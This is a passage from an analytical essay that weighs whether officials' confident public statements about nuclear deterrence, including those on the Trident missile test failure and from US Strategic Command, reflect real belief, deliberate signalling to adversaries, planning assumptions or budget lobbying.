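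West accepted that a serious fault shared by all the missiles might call for more secrecy. Another MP on the committee replied that outsiders could not tell whether this was such a fault. West could only answer, "I am old-fashioned, and I tend to believe what Governments tell me."

The known test record supports some confidence. In The Times' *What went wrong with the Trident missile test launch, in one graphic* (2024), the defence analyst Matthew Savill said the Americans had announced 191 successful Trident firings since 1989 and fewer than ten failures. British and American submarines draw their missiles from the same stock. If a submarine fired eight missiles, each with only an even chance of working, all eight would fail only once in 256 attempts, so an attacker could hardly count on escaping retaliation. The critic David Cullen told CBS News that the British nuclear programme was "not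 functioning", which goes too far if he meant that the missiles could not deter anyone.

But a defect in a part that every missile uses could stop all eight at once. Hyten gave this as the reason for testing. If one missile in a hundred fails, he said, engineers must make sure the fault does not affect the rest. Shapps's claim that the fault was "event specific" was therefore the most important part of his statement, and the public had no way to check it.

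### Whether confident language hides doubt

Officials might speak confidently in public to hide doubt, to help make the threat, to state an assumption used in planning, or to help win funding. An official can have more than one of these reasons at once, but each would leave different evidence.

The best evidence of concealment would be private records of an official expressing serious doubts while publicly denying them. McNamara's account comes closest, though it is a recollection. British ministers concealed a failure, but they may still have been sincerely confident in the missile if engineers had found a harmless cause.

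Concealment is a poor explanation of Strategic Command's words, because Admiral Richard, then its commander, warned Congress in 2021 and 2022 that deterrence could fail. Hyten also said in public that the command's big exercise always "ends bad". The command may well keep more specific worries secret, since Richard could not reveal most of his estimate of the Ukraine crisis. But the general warning that Jacobsen found in a talk at a weapons laboratory was already in congressional testimony.

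### Whether doubt would weaken the threat

Officials might also speak confidently because an adversary is listening. Evidence for this would include private discussions where they chose confident words to influence a foreign government, and confident statements becoming more frequent during crises. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) interviewed more than a dozen experts and found that some allied governments kept their doubts about American credibility private, because they saw little point in airing them and feared that doing so might send adversaries the wrong message.

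An official can warn that China might use a nuclear weapon, as Richard openly did, without making American retaliation less likely. But a warning that the president might refuse to retaliate could make a Chinese attack more tempting, and McNamara kept quiet about that danger. Colby is an exception, because he publicly doubted that a president would use the large nuclear options. He evidently thought that making the case for smaller ones was worth the risk.

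Strategic Command may have meant the word "will" in its post partly for foreign readers. But the rest of the sentence is an odd threat, because it reveals to an adversary how much the American armed forces depend on deterrence. A plain promise to retaliate would have been a better threat.

Official wording can also stay the same while confidence falls. The American defence strategy of 2026 still promises nuclear protection to NATO, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) argues that the Trump administration's attacks on its allies and its threat to annex Greenland have damaged that promise. Rühle replies in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that American guarantees, though long doubted, still discourage allies from building their own nuclear weapons. If so, officials have good reason to keep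 repeating the promise even when allies only half believe it.

### A premise that also helps to win money

If "deterrence will hold" is a planning premise, we would expect planners to use it in plans that also prepare for its failure, and they do. Richard called it an assumption, the military's planning rules put assumptions in the future tense, and the command's war plan described what to do if deterrence failed. Except for the word "fact", this reading explains the post's wording better than concealment or a wish to sound threatening. It does not explain why the command pinned a planning assumption to the top of a public page.

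Budgets may help to explain that. They would be the most likely motive if officials made both confident claims and warnings more often while Congress was deciding what to fund, and less often once the funding was secure. Nobody has published a count of such statements, but their timing is suggestive. In *Reviewing America's Nuclear Capabilities & Posture*, Pincus describes the Senate hearing of April 2021, held while the new Biden administration was reviewing nuclear policy. Richard's written statement repeated his usual warning about deterrence failure and claimed that modernising the nuclear forces had become "something we must do". Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that he had already told reporters there was no reason to change course, and warned him not to limit the president's options.

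Officials can ask for money by arguing that deterrence works and is worth keeping, or that it will fail without new weapons. Jennifer Bradley (2024), an analyst at Strategic Command, wrote of a growing "assurance gap" with allies and suggested that closing it might require new capabilities. Her article is another sign that the command doesn't hide such doubts, but it also gives Congress a reason to fund those capabilities.

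A commander who sincerely thought the forces were decaying would ask for money, so the request does not make the warning false. The warning would be more persuasive if commanders sometimes concluded that they needed less. Butler did, and gave up $40 billion worth of programmes. He later blamed "turf and dollars", among other things, for the size of the Cold War arsenals. But he made those cuts as the Soviet Union was collapsing, whereas Richard faced a Russian arsenal that was being modernised and a Chinese one that was growing quickly.
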